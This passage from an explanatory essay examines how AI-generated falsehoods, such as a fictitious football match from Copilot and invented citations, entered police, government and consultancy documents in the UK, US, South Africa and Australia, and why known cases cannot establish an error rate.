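The written report stated that Maccabi had last played in the UK on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United, but there was no such match. A police interviewee told Cooke's inspectors that the statement came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

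The group made its decision a week before it received the report, so the invented match can't explain the decision. At most, it helped keep the ban in place on 24 October. Yet Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* places the error "behind" the ban in its headline. An investigator who started from that headline would look for the cause of the decision in a report written after it.

### What came from Copilot and what came from people

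The committee also found that some of the main police claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query. Some AI-derived material was already in the letter of 10 October, six days before the decision, so unlike the West Ham match, it could have influenced the outcome. The committee relied partly on confidential evidence and doesn't identify exactly which claims came from Copilot.

It is hard to judge how much influence the letter's inaccuracies had. Cooke's team watched recordings of both oral briefings. The first was accurate apart from one discrepancy about burned flags, and the second didn't repeat them. But the chair had received the letter, and Cooke points out that the police commanders would have had its claims in mind when they recommended the ban.

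At least one of the errors seems to have come from people. According to the written report, 5,000 Dutch officers were on duty in Amsterdam. The Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had deployed 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 when describing a match in Paris. The letter of 10 October and police notes of the briefing both gave a figure of about 2,000. The figure more than doubled in the 13 days between the letter and the report, and anyone who compared the two would have seen the change. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called the 5,000 figure a "professional assumption".

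Another claim in the report, that Maccabi supporters threw members of the public into the river, reversed what had happened. The Dutch police described one Maccabi supporter ending up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

Cooke attributes the pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. He lists seven errors about Amsterdam in the written report, and all seven made the disorder look worse or Maccabi's supporters look more dangerous. Careless copying alone would probably have produced some errors in the other direction. The force also consulted only the Dutch police, although Maccabi had played elsewhere in Europe more recently. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism influenced the recommendation.

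A ban on Copilot would have kept out the false claim about a West Ham match, but it probably would not have removed the bias. People tend to check a claim less carefully when it agrees with their own view, whether it comes from an AI tool or a colleague.

Nobody can rerun the meeting of 16 October with a corrected letter, as engineers could rerun their work after correcting a suspected error. The committee reports that the force's assessment of events in Amsterdam tipped it towards a ban, but police had other reasons for concern, including intelligence that some local people were calling on others to arm themselves before the match. The committee also couldn't rule out political pressure. The evidence therefore shows that claims from Copilot were in the police material before the decision, but not that the decision would have been different without them.

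### Eighty-one days from the report to the admission

The false match entered the record on 23 October 2025, the date of the written report. Neither investigation gives a date for the Copilot search. Aston Villa played Maccabi 14 days after the report. The report's claim about the false match was known to be untrue by 1 December, 39 days after the report, when Guildford answered questions about it in Parliament. In a letter to the committee dated 12 January 2026, 42 days after that, he admitted that the claim came from Copilot.

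During the second period, police gave wrong explanations for the error. On 1 December, Guildford denied that anyone had used an AI search and attributed the match to "social media scraping". A week later, the committee's chair repeated the scraping explanation in the House of Commons, according to Parallel Parliament's *Maccabi Tel Aviv FC*. On 6 January, Guildford told the committee that the match had come from a Google search and that the force did not use AI.

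The committee concluded that Guildford hadn't intentionally misled it. The use of Copilot was unauthorised, and the people who knew about it hadn't told him. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee criticised him for not looking into the evidence himself after its first questions.

The claims about Amsterdam also spread beyond the written report. One officer told Cooke's inspectors that the force had based its main media messages on the report. On 21 November, police repeated one of the disputed claims in a letter to the Home Affairs Committee. In the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Guildford said he stood by what he had told the committee in December. Correcting only the written report would have left these later statements uncorrected.

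Several checks failed before the report reached the advisory group. The force's intelligence structure should validate such material, but some of the report never passed through it. The commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report, but someone at the most senior level of the force approved it. The advisory group could then have compared many of the claims with public accounts of the Amsterdam match. The committee found that the group hadn't challenged the police enough.

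People who had the right information did not always use it. On 1 December, the region's elected police commissioner said he was satisfied with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence, though in the same session he quoted at length from an official Dutch report that contradicted the police account. Wang and colleagues saw agents similarly fail to use correct information they had.

A short note beside the sentence about West Ham would have made most of the search for its origin unnecessary. The note could have said, "Source: Copilot answer. Query and answer saved. No fixture list opened." Guildford could then have given the right explanation on 1 December. More usefully, a reviewer could have seen that nobody had opened a fixture list and checked one before the report went out.

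At the January hearing, committee members pointed out that the minutes of the 7 October meeting didn't mention the Dutch call and referred to an "absence of intelligence". Police insisted they had briefed the group on the call. Because the council had recorded the meeting, investigators could check what police had said.

There is no such record of the Dutch call. The officer took notes by hand, turned them into an email that he sent eight days later, and disposed of the notes. Cooke couldn't establish exactly what the Dutch commanders had said. The email still helps somewhat, because a claim in the letter of 10 October that isn't in the email probably has another source. But nobody can check the claims in the email against the original notes.

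### Hennepin County v. HHS

In the West Midlands case, a witness and a letter confirmed the use of AI. A recent US case has the typical signs of AI-generated references but no such confirmation.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) pays for local programmes that aim to reduce teenage pregnancy. On 23 June 2026, it published two notices inviting applications under new rules. Programmes would have to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which HHS defines as understanding how the body works when healthy. Two counties and two nonprofit organizations sued.

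The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (19 August 2026), by Judge Christopher Cooper, points out that the notices cite studies on body literacy that seem not to exist or not to support the accompanying claims. Cooper calls this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

The count comes from a declaration that the plaintiffs attached to their request for an injunction. It reports that five of the seven cited articles could not be found as cited. Two appeared to be completely made up, and the other three had titles similar to those of real articles in different journals. The opinion gives no separate count of real articles that failed to support a claim.

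None of this proves that HHS used AI. The opinion mentions no prompt, log or admission and makes no finding about how HHS wrote the notices. HHS didn't answer a request for comment from *The Washington Post*, according to HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now*. Citing a similar title in the wrong journal is a typical language model error, but a person working from memory or a bad reference list can make it too. Cooper also ruled early in the case, without the full administrative record and on evidence that HHS had not rebutted.

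The references were a small part of the case, and Cooper mentioned them in only one sentence of his 61-page opinion. He found the policy likely to be unlawful for several other reasons, which would have remained even if the seven references had been genuine. The policy banned "normalizing" teenage sexual activity but did not define this or other important terms. HHS had offered no evidence for requiring every programme to teach abstinence, and it had acknowledged in one of its notices that standards for body literacy education hardly existed.

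*Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) blocked the policy until a final ruling. The judge declined to restore the grants that HHS had terminated in June, because it was less clear that the court had the power to do so.

The plaintiffs filed their request for an injunction on 15 July, 22 days after the notices appeared and eight days before applications closed. The new rules threatened their funding, so they had a strong reason to read the footnotes.

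HHS had faced a similar problem the year before. HealthDay reports that *The Washington Post* examined a White House report on children's health. The report, led by the HHS secretary, had 522 scientific footnotes. At least 21 links were dead, and several cited studies did not exist.

### Withdrawn in South Africa, corrected in Australia

Invented references don't always have the same consequences. They led South Africa's government to withdraw its draft national policy on AI, while the consultancy Deloitte corrected and republished a report for the Australian government.

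The South African draft had passed internal review and Cabinet approval before the government published it for comment on 10 April 2026. On 24 April, the organization Article One wrote to the responsible minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems with the draft. The next day, the news site News24 reported that at least six of the draft's 67 references were fictitious. These details come from Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) reports that Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April, saying that the failure had damaged its credibility.

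Someone could have checked the references at each stage, but apparently nobody did. Malatsi's own explanation appears in the headline of an article by Whitehead (2026), *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. Looking up all 67 references at two minutes each would have taken a little over two hours.

The draft's conclusions may survive. Malatsi said that much of its content had not been significantly challenged, according to Dludla, who covered a parliamentary hearing in May for Reuters. A panel of seven outside experts is reviewing the policy positions as well as the references. Public comment was originally due to close in June 2026. The redraft is now due before Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that, according to van Rooyen (2026) in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*.

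Officials have suggested two possible origins for the false references. Two suspended officials acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the draft without disclosing it. The department's director-general also pointed to a document from Chile that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. When the committee's chair asked whether the false references had come from that document, the director-general wouldn't confirm it because the investigation was still under way.

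If the department kept its files, it could test both explanations by searching for the six references in each version. If they are in the Spanish original, the error began before the document reached South Africa. If they first appear in the translation, a person or tool added them at that stage. If they first appear in the edited draft, ChatGPT is the most likely source. The admission that officials used ChatGPT doesn't show that it invented the references, since they could have used it to edit text that already contained them.

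In Australia, academics alleged that a Deloitte report for the employment department contained fake references and quotations. The *Australian Financial Review* reported the allegations in August 2025, according to Scroll.in. Deloitte confirmed the next month that generative AI had caused errors in footnotes and the reference list. It published a corrected version and later refunded part of its fee. Scroll.in also describes the use of generative AI in a 526-page Deloitte report in Canada.

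Correcting a report makes sense if real evidence still supports every conclusion. Someone has to check this for each conclusion that relied on a false reference. Replacing an invented source with a real one that seems to agree would fix the reference list but repeat the practice of choosing sources after writing the conclusion.

### Why known cases can't give a rate

These cases show that false statements can pass through senior officials and several formal reviews. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because a case becomes known only if someone looks for the error, finds it and makes it public. Lawyers, journalists, academics or members of parliament closely read the documents described here, but a routine report that nobody opposes rarely gets that much attention.

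Courts have some of the best lists of false statements, but these also omit errors that nobody noticed or reported. National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* cites a Canadian count of 249 and notes that it includes only what judges and other adjudicators catch and write about. Judges can also miss invented citations. The magazine mentions a Quebec judgment whose reasons appear to contain fictitious cases, although nobody has definitively established whether AI was responsible.

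Scientific American reports that the researcher Damien Charlotin's count of court decisions about such errors has levelled off at around 350 to 400 a quarter. This could mean that lawyers are submitting no more false citations than before, but it could also mean that judges are catching a smaller share of them or no longer writing about each one.

Suppose journalists find 50 government reports with invented sources in a year. The true total would be 100 if they found half of all such reports, but 2,500 if they found one in fifty. Turning that total into a rate would also require knowing how many reports the government had produced. A rate for AI-assisted reports would require knowing which reports were produced with AI, and in South Africa and the West Midlands the people who used it didn't disclose it at first.

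Known cases also make errors look easier to find than they are, because an invented source that takes ten years to find isn't among them yet. The South African references lasted about two weeks in public, and the West Ham match lasted at most 39 days.

These lists also overrepresent errors that are fairly easy to prove, such as a football match that never took place or an article that a journal never published. It is much harder to notice a plausible number with a real but irrelevant source, such as the 55 °C figure that cites an electronics guide.

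To estimate a rate, researchers would have to check a random sample of public documents, including ones that nobody has complained about. If they checked every reference in 300 randomly chosen reports and found no invented sources, the true share of reports with one would probably be below 1%. That check would not show whether the sources support the claims.
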